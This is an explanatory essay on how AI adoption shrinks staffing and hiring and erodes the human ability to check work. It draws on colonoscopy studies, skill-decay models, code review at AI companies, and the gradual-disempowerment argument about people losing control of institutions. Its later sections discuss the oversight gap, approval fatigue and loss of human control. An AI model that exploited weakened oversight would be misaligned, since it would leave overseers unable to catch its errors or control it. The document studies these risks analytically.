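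Another answer suggests how a smaller staff could start to seem normal even before anyone changes a budget. A tenured law professor said expectations were growing and the volume of work was becoming unmanageable for people who don't use AI. If administrators get used to what professors can do with AI, a professor who doesn't use it may look slow rather than understaffed. But respondents also complained that AI had increased their workloads, so it may not save as much time as administrators hope.

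Two hundred answers can't show how common any of this is, and the AAUP acknowledges that they don't represent its whole membership. Faculty with complaints may also have been more likely to reply. AAUP state conferences ran a much larger survey in the South in 2026, with 2,763 responses from 13 states. *Results from the 2026 Faculty in the South Survey* (Boedy, 2026) describes optimism about AI in those responses, alongside worsening fears about the future of the profession.

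### Who buys AI for a university?

Senior administrators seem to make most of the decisions about AI on campus. The AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) reports on a December 2024 survey that about 500 of 5,000 randomly chosen members answered. Of those, 71% said that administrators overwhelmingly led decisions and initiatives on AI. A quarter used AI for service, administrative and teaching tasks, such as writing recommendation letters and internal reports, mainly because, they said, their work had already become more intense and less valued.

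About nine in ten of the invited members did not reply, so the 71% may not hold for AAUP members in general, let alone all faculty. The survey is also two years old, but newer accounts agree with it. In *Meeting the Moment*, Paris (2026) writes that administrators and technology officers signed multimillion-dollar contracts for chatbots and other AI tools over the previous year. Paris chairs the AAUP committee that produced the December report and was helping to negotiate a union contract on technology, so she is not neutral. The EDU Ledger's *Faculty Turn to AI to Offset Staffing Cuts and Growing Workloads* (2026) lists limited faculty input into technology spending among the concerns in the December report.

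A provost might not even sign off on an adjunct's appointment, but a senior official has to approve an AI contract worth millions, so somebody knows what the software costs. That official may still not know which posts the software has helped to keep empty. *From AI Use to Funding Cuts* (Whitford, 2026) describes a survey of provosts in which roughly seven in ten used AI at least once a week in their own work, but only one in ten said their institution had a centralized AI strategy. A university without a strategy could still compare its AI contracts with its list of vacancies, but it seems unlikely that many do.

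### Growth without layoffs

Wake Technical Community College in North Carolina gives a more positive account. According to The EDU Ledger's *Wake Tech Uses 21 AI Agents to Handle Enrollment Growth Without Layoffs* (2026), the college handled rapid growth with the help of AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks with little supervision. The college says people still make decisions involving empathy, exceptions and students' well-being.

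If that is right, AI may have let the college serve more students without anyone losing a job. But a growing college can avoid layoffs and still hire fewer people than it otherwise would have, as universities did with tenured professors. To tell whether Wake Tech substituted AI for people, we would need to know how many staff it had per student before and after it introduced the agents, and which jobs it had planned to fill.

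Another North Carolina college, Cape Fear Community College, said in October 2026 that it was adding 73 faculty and staff positions because of rising enrollment and new workforce training programs, according to WWAY's *Enrollment growth drives major expansion at Cape Fear Community College* (2026). This does not show that Wake Tech would have done the same without AI. Wake Tech may have created posts too, and Cape Fear needed some of its new employees to run new programs.

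Elsewhere, budget pressure is a simpler explanation than AI for lost campus jobs. The staff cuts that Unglesbee reported for 2025 came while colleges were short of money, and much of the drop in part-time staff may only have reversed a surge the year before. Colleges also added tenure-track faculty in 2025, which we would not expect if AI were replacing teachers.

AI may matter more when budgets recover. If enrollment and research funding return to their earlier levels but colleges leave the staff posts empty, lack of money will no longer be a good explanation for the vacancies. If colleges refill the posts, AI was probably helping people through a shortage instead of replacing their colleagues. It is too early to tell which will happen.

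### A natural experiment with a coding tool

The strongest evidence on hiring comes from outside universities. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational companies that together employ 38% of American programmers. All of them already used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, when it launched Copilot, an AI assistant for companies, in January 2023.

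Companies that bought Copilot early were already hiring more people, so comparing them with companies that didn't buy it would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates when companies were due to review their GitHub contracts. A review brings together the lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff who have to approve new software, so it is a convenient time to add Copilot. The companies had set their review schedules before Copilot existed, so the dates should have been unrelated to their plans for hiring programmers.

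A year after a review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for a review, and their monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6% lower. The reviews led only a minority of companies to adopt Copilot, so the effect on those companies must have been larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut their technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. These companies hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers and about as many experienced ones as before.

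Raymond and Dillon found no meaningful change in separations, which include dismissals and resignations. The dates of contract reviews made no difference to technical hiring before Copilot launched, or to the hiring of accountants and other nontechnical professionals afterwards. This makes it less likely that the reviews simply coincided with general budget cuts. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though it is not obvious which result the company would have preferred.

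The results fit the first step of the registrar example, but they do not show that the permanent staff shrank. Total technical headcount did not change in the first year, because 16 fewer hires a quarter is few for a company with 8,000 employees. If such a company hired 16 fewer people every quarter for five years, and separations stayed the same, it would have 320 fewer employees, or 4% of its current workforce. But Raymond and Dillon warn that hiring could still rise or fall as companies learn what AI can do. Some of the programmers these companies didn't hire may also have found work at smaller employers.

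The companies still wanted people with experience. New hires into senior programming jobs had about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before and were more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. A company can train fewer beginners and keep hiring experienced people as long as other companies train beginners. If most companies cut back on training, experienced programmers may eventually become scarce. This would be another externality, since each company saves the salary of a junior programmer but shares the future shortage with all the others.

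### Fewer openings for young workers

The pattern also appears outside software, although the evidence for a causal effect is weaker. Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, updated May 2026) uses résumé data on about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an AI adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 firms had by March 2025.

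Junior employment at the adopting firms started to fall in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at other firms. Senior employment at the same firms continued on its earlier path. Junior employment fell mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. Their junior employees also became less likely to leave, whereas dismissals would have increased departures.

The decline started only months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when few firms could have handed much junior work to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, though they could not test this directly. If they are right, a job can disappear because a manager believes AI will do the work, before AI can do it. A firm that guessed wrong could start hiring again, and Hosseini and Lichtinger note that the decline might then be temporary.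 But if the remaining staff absorb the work, the firm might never notice its mistake.

The most widely discussed figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They analyzed records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could in principle do, then compared the two most exposed fifths with the other three.

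Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The more exposed group was therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, a shortfall that had grown from 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so the figures do not indicate mass unemployment.

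The difference again came from hiring. After 2022, the rate at which young people left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them. Where people used it mainly to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. This suggests that AI use alone does not lead employers to cut entry-level posts.

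### How much of the decline is due to AI?

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work may have made beginners harder to train. Each could have reduced junior hiring even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several such explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for one difference at a time.

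| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Education matters much more, since adjusting for it halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that there is no gap.

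This can be interpreted in two ways. Graduate jobs may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is good at the kind of textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. Occupations more and less exposed to AI also followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. In their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause.

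National survey data look less alarming. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to check whether graduates aged 22 to 25 had unusual trouble finding work in summer 2026. Unemployment among these graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but that broader rate did not rise significantly either.

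Both findings could be true. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer but takes a sales job instead counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, while the payroll study shows one fewer young programmer. Unemployment is the better measure of hardship, but it is little help in judging whether a profession is still training beginners.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests the hiring explanation more directly with the same household survey. The rate at which young people without jobs moved into the most exposed occupations barely changed relative to workers aged 30 to 49. This is evidence against a collapse in entry-level hiring, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about a quarter. It also leaves out young people who changed jobs.

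Job advertisements raise another doubt. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research by Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. The decline began before ChatGPT was released, and AI would presumably have hit junior jobs harder. They think a general hiring slowdown could explain some of the apparent damage to young workers, who depend most on new openings. Results from other countries are mixed too. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research showing declines among young workers in exposed jobs in Sweden and the United States, but also studies by the OECD and others that found no distinct effect.

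Raymond and Dillon estimate that a wider contraction explains at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022, which helps to limit how much of it can be attributed to AI. At companies that never adopted Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% of the workforce to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in programming, but the economy may well be the reason a graduate couldn't find a programming job in 2024. The size of AI's effect on other professions is still very uncertain.

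### Scattered decisions and company-wide programs

A chief executive's decision to cut thousands of jobs because of AI only weakly resembles academic casualization. The decision may be a bad one, but one person or a small group made it deliberately, knows roughly how many people will lose their jobs, and has to defend it to the board.

Such announcements are also poor evidence of what AI can do. A company might rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit that it hired too many people or that sales are weak. Fairlie and Wu quote Marc Andreessen, who argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting. As a technology investor, he has reasons to play down the harm, but the hiring studies suggest that dismissals have been a small part of AI's effect on jobs so far. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention research on California that found suggestive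 evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

Rules like Shopify's fall in between. The chief executive sets the policy, but individual managers decide whether to request a post, and each request concerns only one team. The company could easily count the posts it approves, but most of the substitution may happen through posts that managers never request, which would be much harder to count.

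The companies Raymond and Dillon studied also only partly fit the university pattern. Their employees generally needed approval from legal, security and purchasing staff to install an AI tool, and companies that bought Copilot usually gave it to most of their technical workers. But the study does not show who then decided to hire fewer junior engineers, because the data would look the same whether the head of engineering ordered it or team leaders each chose it separately.

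Even if each company makes its decisions centrally, companies across the economy decide separately. Hosseini and Lichtinger quote an executive at a recruiting firm saying that marketing agencies had "all but stopped requesting entry-level staff". The agencies did not need to agree on this, and none of them was responsible for how many young people learned marketing, just as no university was responsible for the national mix of professors and lecturers.

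Companies' internal records could show how closely their hiring decisions resemble those at universities. If executives ordered cuts in junior hiring when they bought AI, the process was more deliberate than most casualization. If team leaders decided against hiring a junior as each vacancy arose, and nobody added up those decisions, the process was much like casualization.

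## What happens to the ability to catch errors when AI does the work?

As long as the AI works well, people who use it often catch more errors than they did alone. But they can get worse at catching errors without it, and their employer may not notice until the AI fails. An organization can lose its ability to catch errors because it has fewer people to check the work, because the people who remain lose skill, or because fewer beginners learn enough to replace them. Adding reviewers helps little if none of them can recognize the errors, and retraining current staff won't supply the experts needed in twenty years.

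Economists have built fairly detailed models of these losses, but the evidence for them is thin and partly contradictory.

### Fewer people for more work

An organization can run short of reviewers without dismissing anyone if its output grows faster than its ability to check it. Submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that the conference more than doubled its list of reviewers but added only 31.9% more area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach a decision, so the average area chair's load rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1.

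Judging by the number of reviewers alone, each submission would have seemed to be getting more scrutiny than before. Universities had a similar bottleneck when they hired many more adjuncts but hardly any more professors to sit on committees. The ICLR figures show that an organization can expand one kind of checking while another falls behind, though they do not show that AI caused the rise in submissions.

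### How a better checker can weaken its users

Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, model how staff lose skill. In their model, staff review work alongside an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Their employer decides how much to spend on keeping them skilled, knowing that skill fades without practice or training.

Each source of evidence about an error adds to a total. At a 5% rate of false alarms, the model comes down to two lines:

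- Total evidence = baseline evidence + human skill + the checker's evidence
- Share of errors caught = Φ(√total evidence − 1.645)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability. The baseline, set at 0.25, is what people without special training can see. Each extra unit of evidence from a person or a machine raises detection by less than the one before.

The table compares three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checker, each after a long spell without a failure. The fourth column shows unaided detection, the share of errors people find when the automated tool is unavailable.

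| Checker (its evidence) | Human skill kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (2.25) | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium (6.25) | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong (16) | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strong checker catches almost every error until the checker fails, and then it catches just over 20%. Its staff have become little better at catching errors than untrained people, who would catch about 13%.

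If this organization had kept its staff's skill at 5.12 instead of 0.48, then by the formula it would catch 99.9% of errors while the checker works, instead of 99.3%. Skill costs the same to maintain at the organization with the weak checker, but there the same difference in skill raises detection on an ordinary day from 53% to 87%.

Unlike the 20 departments, which each ignored the harm to the others, the organizations in the table bear the full cost of every error they miss. Letting staff skill decline is still their cheapest choice. Averaged over good and bad periods, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. During failures, the organization with the strong checker misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. If an error does the same damage whenever it happens, the better checker is worth having even though it leaves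 staff less skilled.

That conclusion depends on errors being no more common when the checker is down. A major software update might both disable the checker and introduce new bugs, and the organization would then have kept too little skill. An organization that can pass some of the harm to others will keep even less skill. With the medium checker, an organization that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and when the checker fails, it catches 23% of errors instead of 50%.

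The length of failures matters as well as their frequency. Gan and Gan consider a checker that is down 20% of the time. If failures come and go at random, a first unit of human skill is worth 2.46 to the organization, whether or not the checker is working today. If failures tend to last, that unit is worth only 1.98 while the checker works but 4.38 once it has failed. Management then has the most reason to train people after the checker has failed, when it already needs them to be trained.

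### Training that arrives too late

An organization might plan to retrain its staff if the AI checker fails. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors by hand, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training helps. If it starts at 1, it meets the requirement in the first period but falls short for the next three, at 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729, before the newly trained staff are ready.

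To have 1 left in the last of those four periods, the organization must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. At the moment of failure, it therefore needs about 37% more skill than the job requires. The required reserve grows quickly with the delay. If training took eight periods to help instead of four, the organization would have to start with about 2.09.

The reserve can be smaller if people are already in training or if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice. An organization that can safely stop work until the checker returns may not need a reserve. A bank can probably delay a loan decision for a week, but a hospital can't delay an emergency diagnosis.

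All these numbers come from simulations, and the effect could also reverse. Some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, so a better tool gives people more reason to stay skilled. Staff may also keep their skill through exercises even if they no longer do the routine work.

Gan and Gan suggest testing whether staff can still catch errors by switching the AI checker off and giving them new cases with known answers. If real errors are too rare, the organization can plant some. It must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. The organization should also test the checker alone. If people using the checker do worse than expected from their own skill combined with the checker's evidence, they may be deferring to it or catching only the errors it already catches.

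Such tests need to be large, because a small annual test could easily miss several years of decline. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error on the model's evidence scale is about 0.8, more than twice the 0.37 that the organization with the medium checker would lose in one period without practice.

### The colonoscopy studies

The most direct evidence on how AI use affects people's ability to spot problems on their own comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Hospitals commonly judge doctors by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

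*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

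The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they were surprised that such experienced doctors were affected. They also said that detection rates fell more at centers that had started with higher rates. But a center that does unusually well in one three-month period will often do less well in the next, with or without AI, so the larger fall there may be partly chance.

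Whether AI caused the fall is disputed. The mix of patients may have changed, for example if doctors began choosing AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The study also has a corrigendum, though Gan and Gan still cited the same two rates in September 2026.

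In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but interpret it as "skill reallocation". If AI reliably points out polyps, a doctor may focus less on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to remove. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

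A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

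| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no sign that these doctors had learned to find more without it.

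The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have fallen into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark a spot, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Troya and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that doctors' eyes moved across less of the screen when they used AI.

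The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after AI was removed. But if the two measures are comparable, the data for experienced doctors suggest that a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Norwegian trial, also signed the Polish team's reply, so the disagreement is not simply between opposing groups.

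Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' unaided detection held steady over three years after a hospital introduced AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presented this as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

Aviation has a longer record of the same problem. Gan and Gan cite simulator research in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their hand control better than the thinking skills needed for manual flying. In a study of 126 pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Experience alone may therefore not keep reviewers from losing their ability to catch errors once they stop practicing.

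### How AI can still find more cancer

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports results much more favorable to AI from a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI. AI support did not increase false alarms.

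The Swedish trial is stronger evidence than the Polish study because random assignment makes the two groups of women comparable. But it measured how well radiologists did with AI, while Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors did without it. Both results can be true, just as the strong checker in Gan and Gan's illustration raises detection to 99.3% while unaided detection falls to 21.5%. To find out whether the radiologists had lost skill, someone would have to test them without AI after they had used it for a long time.

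If AI made radiologists about a fifth worse at unaided reading, the same relative fall as in Poland, they would find about 58% of cancers without it. Screening with AI would still find more cancers overall unless the AI was unavailable for more than about 30% of scans. This rough calculation applies a result from one medical specialty to another and assumes that AI caused the decline in Poland, but it suggests that a hospital should not give up a good system merely because its doctors might lose some skill.

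But the average doesn't show that women screened while the AI was failing would do much worse than before. The hospital might not notice the failure if the AI stopped recognizing some kind of tumor without warning. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre similarly said of the colonoscopy study that people may not mind doctors putting in less effort if AI finds more cancer, but that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

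Deskilling could also make AI look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors in the control groups of colonoscopy trials may have become worse at working without AI because they used it for other patients. If the Swedish radiologists read scans for both groups, a similar effect could have lowered the 73.8%, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Why accuracy bonuses stop working

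Reviewers can also stop using their skill without losing it. Bastani and Cachon (2025) argue that the more accurate AI becomes, the more an employer has to pay people to check it carefully, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) restate and extend the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

Suppose careful checking takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort per item and catches every AI error, while careless checking catches none. The employer can't see how carefully reviewers check, so it pays a bonus for each item that turns out to be correct. If AI gets 10% of items wrong, careful checking raises the chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make the effort worthwhile. The minimum bonus rises to $100 if AI gets 1% wrong and to $1,000 if it gets 0.1% wrong. The employer pays this bonus on nearly every item,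 including all those the AI got right.

Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because the AI will usually have got the checked item right. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as AI errors disappear. More complicated rules may slow that growth. As the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the simple bonus rises a hundredfold, but the theoretical minimum for more complicated rules only triples.

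Their remedy is for the employer to plant errors in a small share of the AI's answers and pay a bonus only for catching those. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the bonus is $20, careful checking earns the reviewer an average of $1 per item, however rarely the AI makes a real mistake. The employer pays about $1 per item instead of nearly $1,000.

Planting errors for reviewers to find works only if they can't tell the planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which would look natural but may run out. Reviewers might also get good at finding the kinds of error the employer thought to plant and miss the rest.

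The theory fits people who label data for money better than it fits doctors, who have professional and legal reasons to be careful. But a salaried reviewer who has approved five hundred correct answers in a row may still find it hard to read the next one closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue," in which AI agents ask their human supervisors for permission so often that the supervisors stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper argues that the design of these systems contributes to the problem.

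### Who will train the next experts?

Even if every current reviewer stays good at catching errors, someone has to replace them when they retire. Some firms that adopt AI already seem to hire fewer juniors. But *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) shows that a profession could lose expertise even if every beginner still finds a job.

Ide studies tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down and have to learn by working with someone who has it. One example he gives is an investment banker's ability to notice anomalies that standard procedures miss. In his model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. An expert needs novices to do the routine tasks that machines can't, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert they worked for.

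Because each expert trains more than one novice, there are not enough novices for everyone. The most skilled experts hire them and the least skilled don't produce anything. Each generation therefore copies the best of the one before, and the economy grows. In the long run:

- Growth factor per period = (novices per expert)^θ

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptionally skilled experts are more common. In Ide's example, θ is 0.5 and each expert hires 1.7 novices, so output grows by about 30% per period.

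If AI takes over more of the routine work, so that each expert needs only 1.2 novices, output immediately rises by 68%, because AI is twice as productive as novices and more experts can now produce. But growth falls to about 10% per period. After three periods, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the extra automation, and the gap keeps widening. Ide's discount rate suggests that a period is about ten years.

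In this example, the top experts hire fewer novices, but no novice loses a job because the other novices go to work for less skilled experts who previously could not have hired anyone. The share of experts who train novices rises from 59% to 83%, so the average novice has a worse teacher and has less to teach after becoming an expert.

A novice about to lose a place with a top expert might pay to keep it, because the training would be worth so much later. But novices have no savings, and they can't borrow against skills that a bank can neither verify nor repossess. The most they can offer is to work for nothing, and AI has made their work less valuable. The expert therefore gives up the training place without counting most of its value to the novice and to everyone the novice would later have taught. Ide finds that automation can reduce total welfare for this reason if future generations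 are given enough weight.

The result can reverse if AI saves experts enough time to run more projects at once, because they may then hire more novices in total, which speeds up growth. New kinds of work for novices would have the same effect, and automating tasks that teach people nothing does no harm. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like novices losing places than experts expanding their projects, but he has no data on which experts the affected juniors went to work for, only press reports of graduates joining smaller firms.

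Evidence from other settings makes the mechanism plausible. Research by Oyer, cited by Ide, found that economists who finish their doctorates in a bad year for academic jobs start at lower-ranked institutions and later publish less. Emanuel and colleagues found that young engineers who sat near experienced coworkers got more feedback and later wrote better code.

Ide's model is about output, so extending it to oversight is an inference. That inference seems fairly safe for the banker who spots an anomaly, because the skill is tacit and catches errors. It is less safe if AI can teach tacit skills, a possibility Ide raises but leaves out of his main model.

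### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Engineers at AI companies have already shifted much of their work from writing code to reviewing it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing, described by Infobae, that Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions by September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line.

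Nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care. Automated tests and other AI systems must therefore do some of the checking, or it will not get done. The company has too few reviewers for the work, even if it has not cut any engineers.

AI is increasingly doing work beyond coding. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

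Engineers may also be losing the knowledge they need to review code. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and found even simple problems hard to fix. Experienced developers took shortcuts, such as trusting the AI to follow its plan or assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Beginners may never write enough code to recognize subtle mistakes. Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Gan and Gan, found in an experiment that AI assistance affected how people learned a new programming library, but the effect depended on how they used the AI.

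Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. AI could widen this gap by producing more work, introducing more errors or leaving fewer people who understand the system in detail. It could also narrow the gap. A company can continuously monitor programs that write code, and their logs are easier to audit than a person's thoughts. Engineers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on review, but they could also spend it building the next model faster, which would create more to oversee.

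It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies record how researchers spend their time and which important decisions they leave to AI. They also recommend checking past AI-generated work for defects that reviewers missed, though they expect this to take the most effort. Without these checks, a company can't easily tell whether its engineers approve most changes because the code is good or because they have stopped looking closely.

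## Could this kind of drift cost people control of their institutions?

It could, but the history of universities supports only part of the argument. Faculty senates, department votes and tenure all survived casualization, while the share of teachers with the security to use them shrank. People can therefore keep their formal powers after losing some of what made those powers useful. But the teachers who replaced professors were also people, so casualization doesn't show what an institution does when it no longer needs people.

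### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the best-known version of the thesis. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
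3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behavior, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others.
6. If the losses go far enough, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens to them.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Somebody can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, and because the buyer also earns money by working. In the United States, pay for labor has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. If AI did most of the work, businesses would pay less in wages and have less reason to serve people who no longer earned them.

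Governments also need people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A soldier can refuse an order, and an official can use some judgment in applying a bad rule. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets its money from oil or similar sources and so has less need to listen to its citizens. Culture depends on people too, because a movement that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. AI could keep spreading the movement's ideas without any followers.

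All of this can happen without any AI seeking power. A company that insists on human review may lose business to a faster rival. It also has to follow wage, safety and tax rules when it employs people, but few similar rules when it uses AI.

People also can't count on one system to correct another. Tobacco companies used their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same. A government could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer relied on their taxes.

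The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to afford land, energy or food.

The evidence for the second step is suggestive at best. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is, so a government can have plenty of oil income and still answer to voters. Democracies also tend to treat pensioners well because they vote, even though most of them no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still need everybody else. The first step is also open to dispute. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* points out that the argument relies on institutions being good enough at serving people to correct themselves, so overestimating how good they are would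 affect every later step.

### Would owners, voters and courts keep control?

One of the best objections, from Davidson (2025) in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that even if nobody earns wages, some people will still own the companies, the data centers and the AI. If AI can't own property, all the income goes to human owners. If AI does earn wages, competition between copies could push its pay down to little more than the cost of running it, and governments could tax whatever was left.

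Davidson expects a small group of owners, executives and officials to gain extreme power, and he doubts that they would then lose it. Perhaps a few dozen people would control the leading companies and governments, and truthful AI could warn them if competition was about to ruin them all. He guesses that a future in which AI reliably does what its operators want but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its operators want. He calls these notes very rough.

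This objection is not very comforting for anyone outside the small group, but it changes the question from whether people keep control to which people keep it.

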